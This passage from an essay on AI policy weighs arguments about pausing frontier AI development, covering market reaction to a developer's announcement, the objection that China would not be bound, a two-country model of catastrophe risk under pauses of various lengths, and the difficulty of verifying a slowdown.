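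Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, according to Parekh, but that doesn't settle the matter. Shareholders may have thought that a short delay would cost little, or that the proposed law would protect the company. The two readings can also both be true, because a rule that frees developers from a dangerous race may protect the ones already in it. A clearer sign of sincerity would be a developer supporting a long wait for itself and lighter rules for smaller companies.

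### The objection about China

A law that bound every American developer would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), estimates what a pause could achieve in a race between two countries. If both go at full speed, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leading country stops capability research for 12 months but continues safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both countries stop for 12 months, it falls to 27%. A leader with a large enough head start could therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without its rival's help. In the model, the follower would overtake the leader after that, so a longer pause needs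 an agreement. A two-year pause by both countries would reduce the risk to 7%.

These results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the second country's takeoff is just as dangerous, a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%. Then a catastrophe in China would harm Americans even if the United States had finished first, so the main problem with China is no longer that it might win.

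The objection also applies to open publication, because findings that American developers shared with each other would reach their Chinese rivals too. Rules on releasing models have a different weakness, because they can stop a developer from offering a model but not from using it in its own research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that year to comply with one such set of rules, export controls.

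The White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but verifying a slowdown would require much more access. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries, in which case an agreement would depend on how quickly each could detect secret progress by the other. Amodei's evaluators could look for such progress inside American companies, but the two governments would first have to let inspectors into some of their most closely guarded research.
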